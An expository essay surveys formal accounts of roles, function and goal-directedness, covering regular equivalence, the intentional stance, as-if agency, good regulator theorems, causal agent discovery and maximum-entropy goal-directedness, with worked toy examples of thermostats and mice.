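White and Reitz (1983), in *Graph and semigroup homomorphisms on networks of relations*, therefore introduced *regular equivalence*, under which two members of a network are equivalent if they have the same kinds of tie to equivalent members. The definition refers to itself, but one can check any proposed grouping against it. Grouping the two doctors together and the three patients together passes, because every doctor treats a patient and every patient has a doctor. *Analysis of the Neighborhood Pattern Similarity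 Measure for the Role Extraction Problem* (2020) summarises such a grouping as a *role graph*, with one point for each role. Here it would have two points and an arrow from doctors to patients.

Other groupings pass too. We can put Tom and Una together and leave everybody else separate, or leave all five people separate. Borgatti and Everett (1989), in *The Class of All Regular Equivalences*, prove that the regular equivalences of a network form a lattice, an ordered family that runs from the finest grouping to the coarsest. Here the coarsest grouping gives doctors and patients. But if we record only who meets whom, without a direction, it puts all five people into a single role, because everybody meets somebody. The modeller therefore has to record the right kind of tie to find the roles. *Network positions in active learning environments in physics* (2020), a study of students' networks,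 uses structural equivalence partly to avoid having so many valid groupings, although it describes regular equivalence as the more appealing concept.

The mathematics of social roles is closely related to that of strings. *Axiomatic Ranking of Network Role Similarity* (2011) identifies regular equivalence with *bisimulation*, which computer scientists use to decide when two states of a machine behave alike. For example, suppose a machine counts a's from 0 to 3, then starts again, and accepts a string if the count ends at 0 or 2. Grouping its states by regular equivalence, while keeping accepting states apart from the others, merges 0 with 2 and 1 with 3. The result is the two-state machine that Myhill and Nerode's theorem requires.

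### How much of the mathematics is missing

These results count against the claim that mathematics has no theory of roles outside grammar. The theory of social roles is older than many of its critics suppose, though sociologists had also complained that it was missing. In 1976, Boorman and White wrote in *Social Structure from Multiple Networks. II* that there was no model of roles comparable with the fundamental models elsewhere in their field. The textbook *Introduction to social network methods* later called the discovery of roles through regular equivalence perhaps the most important intellectual development in the study of social networks. Both theories define a role entirely by relations, so they also meet the third requirement, that different materials can serve the same function.

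But we can't always learn what parts do from the class of substitutes they belong to. mrcbarbier makes this complaint about formal theories of meaning, which derive the truth of a sentence from the truth of its parts. He says such a theory, applied to bodies, could express that an animal survives the death of its hair but not of its heart, without explaining what either does. Similarly, in social networks, the role graph for doctors and patients is identical to one for teachers and pupils, so we can't distinguish healing from teaching by the graph alone. In the example of the even a's, however, the rule for joining strings shows that an even string leaves the state as it was and an odd string reverses it, which is all there is to know about either role.

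The classes the mathematics finds may also differ from the roles people recognise. *Introduction to social network methods* cites Marx's definition of a worker as somebody who sells control of their labour to a capitalist, so neither role makes sense without the other. Regular equivalence suits this kind of definition. But the textbook warns that the labels people give one another, and the expectations attached to them, only partly determine how they interact.

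A larger gap is that we still have to supply the requirement on the whole, as we do for functional information. A surgeon's silent pump can replace the heart if we require a body to keep its blood moving, but a loudspeaker can replace it if we require a steady thump.

Substitution accounts for malfunction only in part. A failing heart is not among the things that would keep this body alive in that position, so we can say it falls short of what the position requires. But a stone in the same place would also fall short, and nobody would call it a defective heart. To distinguish the two, we need a reason to say that the heart is for pumping, such as its ancestry or structure.

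### Reading the requirement off the object

In *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, Ramana, Steve and John discuss whether an object's own structure could provide such a reason. They begin with a *swamp heart*, an exact copy of a heart that forms by chance in a swamp and so has no function on a strict historical account. Ramana thinks the historical account misses the point. Evolution explains how an unlikely arrangement such as a heart came to exist, but he wants to know what about the arrangement makes pumping its function.

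Steve doubts that everything with a function has that function intrinsically. A hammer is for driving nails because people use it that way, and somebody who used it only to hold a door open might seem to give it a new function. John offers a jigsaw puzzle as a clearer case of intrinsic function, since even an alien might see that the pieces are supposed to fit together. Steve imagines in reply a person who spends decades collecting pieces of driftwood that happen to fit into a solid ball. John answers that the pile of pieces has this purpose, but scattered pieces don't. As the pieces drift apart, the arrangement looks less like something made to fit.

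John makes this more precise using program length. An object is well described as optimised for some objective if the shortest program that generates it contains an instruction to maximise that objective, and programs without such an instruction are much longer. For instance, an assembled hundred-piece puzzle is one of 100! ways of assigning pieces to places, so listing the positions takes about 525 bits. If we already know the shapes of the pieces, "place them so as to leave the smallest gaps" takes far fewer. Swapping two pieces adds about 12 bits to specify which two, so the advantage shrinks as the puzzle becomes more disordered.

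The proposal would treat a swamp heart and an ordinary heart alike. It might also distinguish pumping blood from making noise, since "maximise the flow of blood" could help to predict the one-way valves, while "maximise the noise" probably would not. A heart with a hole in it might still be best described as a pump, plus a short note about the hole. The proposal also avoids the worst problem with unrestricted rewards, because an objective that rewards only one exact arrangement of parts takes as many bits to write down as the arrangement itself.

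Nobody in the discussion carries out the calculation for a heart, and no general procedure can find the shortest program for an object. The proposal may also attribute an objective to a salt crystal. The crystal's atoms are arranged so as to minimise their energy, so a short program for it may well contain an instruction to minimise energy. Steve raises a similar worry about rocks, which one could compress very well by stating the laws of physics and the conditions under which they formed. John would count only the further compression that an objective provides to somebody who already knows the physics. This excludes the crystal but makes an object's function depend on what the observer knows. Ramana welcomes this because, once the background knowledge is fixed, which descriptions are shorter is a matter of fact.

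Towards the end, Steve asks whether describing a heart as optimised for pumping is the same as saying that it is supposed to pump. Ramana suggests that the "supposed to" comes from us: when something works for a purpose we care about, we want it to go on working as conditions change. A commenter adds that such judgements depend on an assumed range of conditions. A heart is supposed to pump only within narrow limits of temperature and blood chemistry, and a hammer that falls into the gears of a machine and breaks it is not performing its function. The commenter thinks it is hard to derive these conditions from first principles. An account that starts from the object alone would therefore also need information about where the object normally works, since a hammer's shape does not determine whether it is normally used in a carpenter's hand or a gearbox.

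## Describing a system as if it had goals and beliefs

Even if purposes come partly from the people who describe a system, we can still ask which systems fit a description in terms of purposes. The philosopher Daniel Dennett approached this question by distinguishing three ways to predict a system's behavior, such as the next move of a chess computer. From the *physical stance*, we trace the currents in the computer's circuits. From the *design stance*, we ignore the circuits and assume that each part of the program performs its function, so our predictions fail when a part malfunctions. From the *intentional stance*, we assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules, and we look for its best move.

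The choice of stance depends on how well each one predicts and how much effort it takes. Newton's laws predict a falling stone's path more easily than a goal does. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) points out that if we said the stone wants to reach the ground, we would still have to explain why it follows a parabola. Dennett considers the thermostat the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. The rule "heat when the room is below the setting" and the goal "keep the room near the setting" describe it about equally simply.

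*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) tests whether a system's physical dynamics are consistent with those of a rational agent with beliefs and goals, rather than comparing predictions. The paper is part of a research programme on *as-if agency*, which leaves open whether a thermostat really is an agent.

### A hidden success signal

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) starts from a system's visible behaviour. At each step the system produces an action, possibly at random, and receives a sensor reading. Its policy gives the probability of each action after every possible history of actions and readings.

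An observer then imagines an environment that responds to the actions with readings and, at some steps, sends a success signal that the system never receives. The policy is optimal for this environment if no other policy has a higher probability of at least one success. If the policy is optimal, the observer may attribute the imagined environment to the system as its beliefs and its goal, even if the real environment is quite different.

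Suppose a thermostat switches the heater on when the room is cold. An observer can model the room as becoming comfortable with probability 0.9 if the heater is on and 0.1 if it is off, and count comfort as success. Switching the heater on is then optimal. It is also optimal if the observer's model says the heater makes freezing more likely and freezing counts as success. The observer can therefore describe the thermostat as wanting a warm room and understanding heaters, or as wanting a frozen room and misunderstanding them. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the environment is known, which rules out the second description, but many reward functions still fit the thermostat's behavior.

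### Which systems fit a description

Every system fits some description of this kind, because the observer can imagine that success is equally likely whatever the system does. As with a constant reward, we learn nothing about the system from such a description, so McGregor and colleagues also ask which policies can be the *only* optimal one for some imagined environment. They prove that these are exactly the deterministic policies, in which no action is chosen at random.

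The proof that every deterministic policy qualifies uses an environment that sends random readings and gives a 3/4 chance of success at every step until the system does something the policy would not have done. After that, success is impossible. A system that follows the policy eventually succeeds with probability 1. One that departs from it at the first action has had only one chance to succeed, so it fails with probability 1/4, and one that departs at the second action fails with probability 1/16. A later departure is less likely to cause failure, but some chance of failure always remains. Success must never be guaranteed at any step, because the system could then do anything afterward without lowering its score.

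The other half of the proof concerns policies that use chance. If a thermostat tosses a coin to decide whether to heat the room on a cold morning, its probability of success is the average of the probabilities for heating and for not heating. One of these is at least as high as the average, so tossing the coin cannot be the only optimal policy.

Describing a thermostat with the testing environment gives it the very strange belief that it must do exactly what it does or have no chance of success. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such descriptions are often useful, and acknowledge that their framework does not rank one description above another. The framework also can't distinguish beliefs that are true in the same circumstances, such as the beliefs that a jar holds seven biscuits and that the square of the number of biscuits is 49.

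A leaking pond, modelled deterministically, can be the unique optimum for some imagined environment, just as a chess computer can. The framework therefore fails the fourth requirement, that some systems should have no purposes. To exclude the pond, we would have to restrict the beliefs and goals that an observer may attribute to it.

### Updating beliefs without knowing about success

A rational agent's beliefs should change as it learns more. McGregor and colleagues find that the beliefs an observer attributes to a system change roughly by Bayes' rule, but with an unexpected addition. They explain this addition with an abstract two-step problem.

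A robot carrying several copies of a letter has to deliver one to a porter. It pushes a copy through the front door but cannot tell whether he has picked it up. There is a 0.9 probability that he has picked it up and gone to the back door. Otherwise, he is still near the front door and hasn't noticed the letter. The robot has time to visit one door and hand him another copy if he is there.

By Bayes' rule, the porter is probably at the back, so going there gives the robot a 0.9 chance of handing him a copy. But if he is at the back, he already has the letter, so going there leaves the total probability of delivery at 0.9. Going to the front raises it to 1, so the optimal robot goes there, as if it were certain that the first copy had not reached him.

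The general theorem is that if a policy is optimal for an imagined environment, the rest of the policy is optimal for an updated version of that environment. The update is based on the actions and readings so far and on the assumption that no success has occurred. McGregor and colleagues call this kind of updating *value-laden filtering*. The theorem resembles the principle that what remains of an optimal plan must itself be optimal, which the mathematician Richard Bellman used to calculate such plans.

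The observer can use the ordinary form of Bayes' rule by first changing the imagined environment so that success can happen only once. A second copy of the letter then doesn't count. We can describe the robot as believing with probability 0.9 that the porter is at the back, yet preferring the front because only a delivery there would count. The theorem ensures that the updated description fits the robot, but many other descriptions also fit.

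### Systems with little memory

Real systems can't follow every possible policy, so McGregor and colleagues also compare a system only with others that have the same limitations. Their main example is a version of the *absent-minded driver*, a problem that the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 1997. A driver has to leave a motorway at the second of many identical exits, but cannot remember whether she has passed any. If she continues with probability p at each exit, she leaves at the right one with probability

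p(1 − p)

Her chance of success is highest at p = ½, where it is a quarter. For a driver without memory, tossing a fair coin at each exit is the only optimal policy, so a uniquely optimal policy no longer has to be deterministic.

Updating also fails when the driver passes the first exit. The next exit is now the correct one, so it would be best to leave immediately. She still tosses a coin, although another driver with no memory would do better from here if she were more likely to leave. An observer who updates the beliefs attributed to her in the usual way will therefore find that she no longer acts optimally on them.

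This failure can also occur without chance. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), the companion paper that contains the proofs, describes a system that must make a special opening move and then copy whatever readings it receives. It has just enough memory states to copy every reading. Its best option is to use one of those states for the opening move and give up copying one reading. After the opening move, it would do better if it could use all its memory for copying.

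Updating works for any class of policies in which a system can switch to another member's behaviour after one particular history and still belong to the class. Limits on memory can prevent such a switch, because the system has to remember the history to know when to switch.

### Reading internal states as beliefs

In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) ask when each internal state of a system can represent a probability distribution over something hidden. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever a reading moves the system to a new state, applying Bayes' rule to the old state's distribution gives the new state's distribution.

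A simple counter can meet this condition. It starts at 0, goes up by 1 when a coin lands heads and goes down by 1 when it lands tails. Suppose the coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads two thirds of the time or one that lands heads one third of the time. Each head doubles the odds that it is the first coin and each tail halves them, so when the counter shows k, the odds are 2ᵏ to 1, and we can interpret the counter as believing this. If the two possible coins instead land heads three quarters and one quarter of the time, the odds are 3ᵏ to 1. Interpreting the counter as believing those odds is just as consistent, and its workings do not favour either interpretation.

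Defenders of the free energy principle usually look for one privileged set of beliefs tied to a system's actual surroundings, whereas McGregor and colleagues consider every consistent attribution, even if the system would have to be completely wrong about where it is.

### Weighing goals against mechanisms

Orseau and colleagues return to Dennett's idea that some descriptions are better than others, and they try to measure how much better. Their observer begins by giving equal probability to two possibilities. The system may be an *agent*, which pursues a goal, or a *device*, which responds mechanically to its inputs. Each possibility covers many specific descriptions, with prior probabilities of their own. If A is the probability that the agent descriptions together assign to the observed behaviour, and D is the probability that the device descriptions assign to it, Bayes' rule gives

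P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

The method was tested on a small grid with walls and balloons of four colours. An agent heads for one of the balloons, perhaps making mistakes. A device chooses its move based on its previous move and whatever is directly in front of it. For a system that went round in circles for 25 steps, the odds were hundreds of millions to one in favour of a device. For one that went straight to the magenta balloon, they were about 940 to one in favour of an agent. Another system took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, which was only 36 steps away. The odds were still about 100,000 to one in favour of an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach by simple reactions.

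These results depend on which descriptions the observer allows. A system that turned whenever it met a wall was classified as a device, but "avoid walls" was not one of the four possible goals. Another system headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. It was overwhelmingly likely to be an agent if the observer allowed agents to change goals, but otherwise the device description fitted far better. A system that moved at random had a 92% probability of being a device, although both kinds of description fitted it badly.

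Choosing the priors is harder when the observer considers every possible program. Some device programs simulate an agent, so if shorter programs are more probable, describing an agent as a device adds only the fixed length of the simulator to the description. Penalising slow programs weakens this effect, but it may make everything look like an agent, since the penalty doesn't count the planning calculations in agent descriptions. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising the agents' goals more heavily to compensate.

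These choices matter because, by the theorem about deterministic policies, even behaviour that comes from a simple mechanical rule is the best way to pursue some goal in some imagined environment. The comparison can still classify the system that runs in circles as a device, but only because the prior over goals excludes contrived ones or makes them improbable.

### Must a good regulator contain a model?

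In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." Suppose the outdoor temperature is 0, 10 or 20 degrees, and a heater keeps a room at 20 by warming it at 20, 10 or 0 degrees an hour, respectively. The same outdoor temperature always produces the same heater output. Conant and Ashby's theorem is that the simplest of the best regulators must have this property. They count such a regulator as a model because its states form a simplified image of the system's states.

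The theorem proves less than the title claims. If the house has equally powerful gas and electric heaters, a regulator can choose between them by tossing a coin and keep the room just as steady, but its action is then not a function of the weather. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) notes that the theorem excludes this regulator as unnecessarily complex, so it does not apply to every good regulator. John Baez and John Wentworth had already made this criticism in blog posts.

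The original version also assumes that the regulator knows the system's state perfectly, according to *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026). A regulator counts as good if it minimises the entropy of the outcome, so one that keeps a room at exactly 45 degrees is as good as one that keeps it at 20.

In 1976, Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published a related result in control engineering, the *internal model principle*. Roughly stated, a controller can completely cancel a class of disturbances, and keep doing so when the system's details change slightly, only if it contains a copy of the process that generates the disturbances. The integral thermostat, which adjusts its output until there is no error, is an example. A constant outdoor temperature follows the rule "stay the same", and so does the thermostat's output when the error is zero.

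If the outdoor temperature rises by 1 degree an hour, the output has to fall at the same rate. Under the rule du/dt = g(20 − T), the output falls only while the room is above 20 degrees. With g at one quarter, the room settles at 24 degrees. A suitable controller with a second running total can remove this 4-degree gap, because two running totals can keep the output rising or falling steadily even when the room is at 20 degrees.

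*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) connects this kind of model with interpreting internal states as beliefs. According to Virgo and colleagues, the connection holds only if the controller can fully observe the system it controls. Their own theorem drops that condition and applies to every good regulator, but it uses a weaker definition of having a model.

The observer first chooses a *good set* of combined states of the agent and its environment. The agent is a good regulator if some of these states form a group that the combined system never leaves. A thermostat that should keep a room between 19 and 21 degrees shows how the theorem finds beliefs. The heater raises the temperature by 1 degree at each step when it is on, and the temperature falls by 1 degree when it is off. The thermostat switches on at 19, switches off at 21 and makes no change at 20. Starting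 with the heater on at 19, the system goes through four states:

- on at 19;
- on at 20;
- off at 21;
- off at 20.

When the heater is on, the temperature is 19 or 20, so the observer treats the "on" state as believing that the temperature is 19 or 20. Likewise, the observer treats the "off" state as believing that it is 20 or 21. Suppose the heater is on and the next reading is 20. An ideal reasoner would be certain that the temperature is 20, but the thermostat stays on, so its attributed belief is still "19 or 20". The theorem allows this because a system may forget information, as long as it never rules out a possibility that the evidence leaves open.

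Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can in this way attribute beliefs to it that always imply its goal is being met. Even a doorstop meets this condition, though it has only one state, so the observer attributes to it one belief that never changes. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change as she rules out suspects. Their theorem gives no criterion for when a system differs enough from a doorstop for its model to be worth taking seriously.

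The observer still has to decide where the agent ends, what its goal is, and which group of states to use. The good set provides a standard for malfunction. If a fault lets the room drift outside 19 to 21 degrees whatever its starting state, the thermostat is no longer a good regulator. But the observer supplied that standard, so the fifth requirement, that purposes should be derived, is still not met.

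### Agents that succeed at many goals

A stronger conclusion is possible if an agent can pursue many different goals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that receives a goal and chooses its actions without using chance. The agent can observe the whole state of its environment. The environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and the probabilities of moving between them don't change. A goal may be a sequence of up to n steps, or a choice between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot may have to make a repair or find an engineer.

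Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with probability P. We can give the agent a goal with two alternatives, that the door opens at most k times in a hundred presses or that it opens more than k times. The agent must commit to one with its first action, before it presses the button. A competent agent commits to the more likely one. If we repeat this for different values of k, the value at which its choice changes gives us an estimate of P.

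Richens and colleagues use choices of this kind to estimate all the environment's probabilities. If the agent's chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, the error in an estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 51, the error is at most about 0.105. Raising n to 501 reduces this to about 0.033. The error may be much larger relative to the true probability when events are rare. If the door opens once in a thousand presses, the bound for n = 51 is about 0.0067, more than six times the true probability. In experiments, the method recovered accurate models even from agents that strongly violated the theorem's assumption that they are competent.

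They also show that an agent may need no such model if it is optimal only for goals about the next state. To open a door immediately, for example, it only has to know which of two buttons is more likely to work. It would choose the same button whether the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), argues that the main conclusion still holds when the agent observes only part of its environment and when chance is involved.

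The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model, because the world is its own best model. The theorem counts against his claim for agents that can handle long sequences of goals. But such an agent contains a model only in the sense that we can calculate one from its choices. A table listing a good action for every goal and history would also contain a model in this sense, even though no separate part of it represents the world.

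The calculation also requires knowing which goal the agent is pursuing each time, much as inverse reinforcement learning requires knowing the environment. McGregor and colleagues start with the policy alone, so we can describe their thermostat as wanting a warm room or a frozen one, depending on what we say it believes about heaters.

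## Measuring how goal-directed a system is

Both a doorstop and a detective can be described as having goals and beliefs, so we need a way to compare how well such descriptions fit. One approach is to change the consequences of a system's actions and see whether its behaviour changes too. Another is to measure how much a supposed goal improves our predictions of the system's behaviour. Both approaches use causal models, which consist of variables and arrows from causes to effects.

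In a causal model of a mouse looking for cheese, one arrow might run from the mouse's move to its position, and another from its position to whether it gets the cheese. If the modeller labels the move a *decision variable* and getting the cheese a *utility variable*, the diagram becomes a decision problem, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected utility. Usually the modeller chooses these labels, and so supplies the goal.

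### Changing what actions lead to

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose finding the labels by experiment. They define an agent as a system that would choose a different policy if its actions had different consequences. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would choose a different price if it learned that its customers cared more about price.

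In their main example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. Suppose the experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips three times out of four, and lets it learn this over many trials. Left is now the better choice, and a mouse that wants the cheese will switch.

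This does not yet show whether the mouse wants the cheese or just wants to be on the right. The experimenter can find out by making the cheese independent of the mouse's position, for example by handing it out at random. A mouse that moved right only to get the cheese will then stop responding to changes in the ice. Finding the goal through experiments comes closer to meeting the fifth requirement, that purposes should be derived, than inferring a reward from a single policy does.

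Kenton and colleagues prove, under strong assumptions, that their procedure finds the right labels. Every agent must know about each change and respond to it optimally, and it must have a fixed way of choosing between equally good policies. The experimenter must also be able to make each variable depend on its causes in any way she likes. Under weaker conditions the procedure still finds the decisions, but it may label other variables as decisions too. The procedure also can't distinguish a mouse that hasn't noticed the change in the ice from the rock.

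A thermostat by itself fails the test, because it would go on switching on its device in a cold room even if somebody replaced the heater with a cooler. Its designers would have wired it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They say the same of most programs trained by reinforcement learning, where the finished policy is fixed but training in a different environment would have produced a different one. Counting the design process distinguishes the thermostat from the thin partition that warmed a room from a cellar, as long as nobody designed the partition for that purpose. But it relies on the designers' purposes, as Taylor said any such account would have to.

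Natural selection can play the role of the designers. If a heart valve's closing no longer helped an animal, the valve wouldn't change, but the valves of the animal's descendants might change over many generations. Applied to organs this way, the test is close to the selected effects account of function.

### How much a goal helps to predict behaviour

The experiments require separate variables, such as the slipperiness of the ice, for how each thing depends on its causes. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that nothing determines which variables should count as separate in this way. One can draw essentially the same causal model with or without them, and Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds an agent in only one version.

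Their own measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, avoids the distinction. It follows the intentional stance, the view that we may attribute a goal to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict what it does.

Suppose that a mouse sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and goes towards it with probability 0.8. Its utility is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it does not, so its expected utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Before we can measure how well this utility function predicts the mouse's actions, we need to specify how it generates predictions. If it always predicted the best action, it would predict this mouse poorly, because the mouse sometimes goes the wrong way.

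MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of expected utility a mouse could achieve and, for each level, take the most random policy that achieves it. A mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time on both sides has an expected utility of 0.6. So does a mouse that always finds the cheese on its left but only 60% of the time on its right. However, the utility function gives no reason to expect a difference between left and right. The first policy is more random, with an average entropy of 0.50 compared with 0.34 for the second, using natural logarithms as this measure does.

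For a single decision, the most random policies have the form

π(d) = e^(βU(d)) / Σ e^(βU(d′))

where U(d) is the expected utility of action d, the sum runs over all available actions, and β is the *rationality parameter*. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and a larger β favours the better ones. For the mouse, the probability of going to the cheese is

e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)) = 0.8

so e^(2β) = 4 and β = ln 2, or about 0.69.

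We score a prediction by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did. With β = ln 2 this is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50

whereas a guess of one half each time scores ln ½ = −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69. When there are several decisions in a sequence, the gains add up:

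MEG = max over β of E[Σ (ln π_β(d) − ln(1/n))]

where n is the number of actions available at each decision. In bits, the first mouse's score is 0.28, which is the rate at which Kelly's gambler could grow her money with a tip that is right 80% of the time.

The score can't be negative, because β = 0 is always allowed and predicts exactly as well as chance. Its maximum is the sum of ln n over all decisions, which a system reaches if it always takes a uniquely best action. For ten choices between two options, the maximum is 6.9. The 80% mouse would score about 1.9 over ten such choices, so its behaviour is typically about seven times as probable under the goal as under chance. Larger problems offer more opportunities to collect evidence, so their scores are not directly comparable with those from smaller problems.

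The zero point and unit of a utility function are arbitrary, so the score should not depend on them. If we change the mouse's utilities from +1 and −1 to +2 and −2, the best β halves, and the predictions and the score stay the same. If β were fixed at 1, the same change would raise the average log probability for a mouse that always goes to the cheese from −0.13 to −0.018, even though its behavior had not changed.

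Multiplying the utilities by −1 doesn't change the score either, so a perfect avoider scores as high as a perfect seeker. A mouse that always runs from the cheese does exactly what we would predict with a negative β of unlimited size, so it also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to measure how unlikely it is that a system's performance is an accident. They mention that one could make the score negative when a system does worse than chance. The sign would separate seekers from avoiders, but it would not show whether an avoider dislikes cheese or wants it and is always wrong, as with the chess player who might be trying to lose.

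If we don't know a system's goal, we can search for the utility function with the highest score, but we have to choose which variables the function may depend on. If it may depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, so we would learn little by measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes. If we leave out the variable that the system actually pursues, the score may be misleadingly low.

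Unlike the experiment on the ice, the measure also can't separate means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if decisions affect an outcome only through an intermediate state, a system scores at least as high for the intermediate state as for the outcome. For example, a system that is goal-directed about next week must be at least as goal-directed about tomorrow, so we don't have to look far ahead for evidence of goal-directedness.

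One test of the measure used a windy grid of 4 by 10 squares, where an agent has to reach a goal without being blown off a cliff. An agent that acted at random 10% of the time scored 2.4 for the grid's own reward, but 26.1 for the best utility function the search found. The gap probably arises because the most random policies make most of their mistakes where they lose little reward, while this agent made mistakes just as often beside the cliff as elsewhere. A system can therefore score low for its actual goal because of where it makes its errors.

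The score depends only on behaviour, so it doesn't distinguish the thermostat from the partition if the modeller treats the flow of heat as a decision in both rooms. The rock in the pipe scores 0 if staying put is its only option. If the modeller adds the option of moving aside, which the rock never takes, and counts a blocked pipe as success, the rock scores 0.69. The measure therefore meets the fourth requirement, that some systems should have no purposes, only when the modeller already knows which systems have options.

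### Cheese, black holes and a second mouse

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their objections is that, without some qualification, the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence. If a mouse is in a grid with no cheese, every policy is equally good at getting cheese, so wandering at random looks the same as searching. In another example, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls into it whichever way it goes.

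MacDermott and colleagues have proved that a system always scores 0 for a utility it cannot affect. The black hole scores 0 for the same reason. All policies have the same expected utility, so the most random policy chooses actions by chance and predicts behaviour no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that if 0 is also the highest possible score, all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the missing cheese. That is true, but a score of 0 means only that the behaviour provides no evidence. To find out whether a mouse in an empty grid is looking for cheese, we could add some and see whether its behaviour changes. We can't run this test on the chemists searching for a nonexistent element, since nobody can supply one.

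Goals can also be more or less specific. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just something to eat. It might want the cheese now or want it for later. Rajcic and Søgaard think distinguishing such goals requires definitions too precise to be practical outside toy examples.

The measure can distinguish some of these goals if we choose the right test. Suppose a mouse always chooses cheddar over an empty corner, but chooses equally often between cheddar and brie. In the first choice alone, "wants only cheddar" and "wants any cheese" both score 0.69. With both choices together, "wants any cheese" still scores 0.69, because it correctly predicts that the mouse will choose cheddar and brie equally often. "Wants only cheddar" scores 0.26, because it predicts an equally strong preference for cheddar in both choices. But each test distinguishes only the goals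 it was designed to distinguish, and no test can distinguish goals that would lead to the same behaviour in every situation.

Experiments on a windy grid show this difficulty. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal from one square to four, the optimal agent's goal-directedness score for its actual reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, while the best utility function they found scored 35.4. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted its behaviour better than the one it had been optimised for. Blocking those squares would show whether the agent would go to the others.

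The calculation becomes much harder when two mice compete for the cheese and each can see what the other does. If one walks away from the cheese, the other has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move depends on the other's policy, so the causal diagram contains a loop. Game theory can handle some loops by looking for equilibria, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

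We can still measure one mouse at a time by treating the other as part of its surroundings, as long as the other's policy stays the same. Kenton and colleagues' procedure allows policies to depend on each other, but it assumes that the agents reach an equilibrium after every change. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves note that people rarely reason about each other's reasoning beyond two or three levels, so a model that predicts people may not need an endless regress. But they are right that a score calculated against one fixed opponent may not hold when the opponent adapts.

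Looking inside the system may not avoid these problems. Researchers do this by training a second program, called a *probe*, to recognise a goal from a network's internal numbers. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks on one of two tasks, then tested whether probes could identify the task from each network's weights. The probes did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a network can realise the same goal in too many ways for a probe to recognise it. They also argue that a goal need not be fully inside the system. A mouse looking for cheese, for example, may be aware only of looking for something yellow.

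Their experiment shows that raw weights are a poor place to look in those networks. Other probes have found more by reading *activations*, the numbers a network computes as it processes a particular input. The yellow cheese case is harder, because we can't use a probe to determine whether "cheese" or "yellow things" better describes what the mouse is after. To find out, we would have to change the mouse's surroundings, for example by offering it yellow soap.

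### Does dependence on a frame make a measure arbitrary?

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues give a more general argument against a single correct answer. They start from a definition of an agent as a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that an observer must choose a *reference frame* before applying any of these four conditions.

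Whether a stick falls inside the boundary of the person using it depends on what they are doing with it. Kenton and colleagues accept that whether they find an agent depends on which variables the model includes. Abel and colleagues take this to show that the source of an action also depends on a frame. Attributing a goal requires some principle for ruling out absurd goals. Adaptation also depends on what counts as a change. For example, a policy that turns left at a red light and right at a green one changes its action with the light, but the policy stays the same.

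Speed also depends on a frame. Someone walking forwards through a train may move at 5 kilometres an hour relative to the carriage and 105 relative to the ground. We don't call speed arbitrary, because everyone who uses the same frame gets the same number and a simple rule converts one number into the other.

Measures of goal-directedness pass the first of these tests. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent and the thermostat alone is not, but these answers are consistent because they are about different systems. Kenton and colleagues give a similar example from reinforcement learning, in which one part of a program, the *critic*, predicts rewards and another, the *actor*, uses those predictions to choose actions. A detailed diagram shows two agents with different goals, while a coarser one shows a single agent that pursues reward. Kenton and colleagues regard both diagrams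 as accurate.

A rule for converting between frames is mostly missing. MacDermott and colleagues' theorem about intermediate states is a partial one, since it relates the scores for two sets of variables by an inequality. No comparable result relates the rock with one option to the rock with two.

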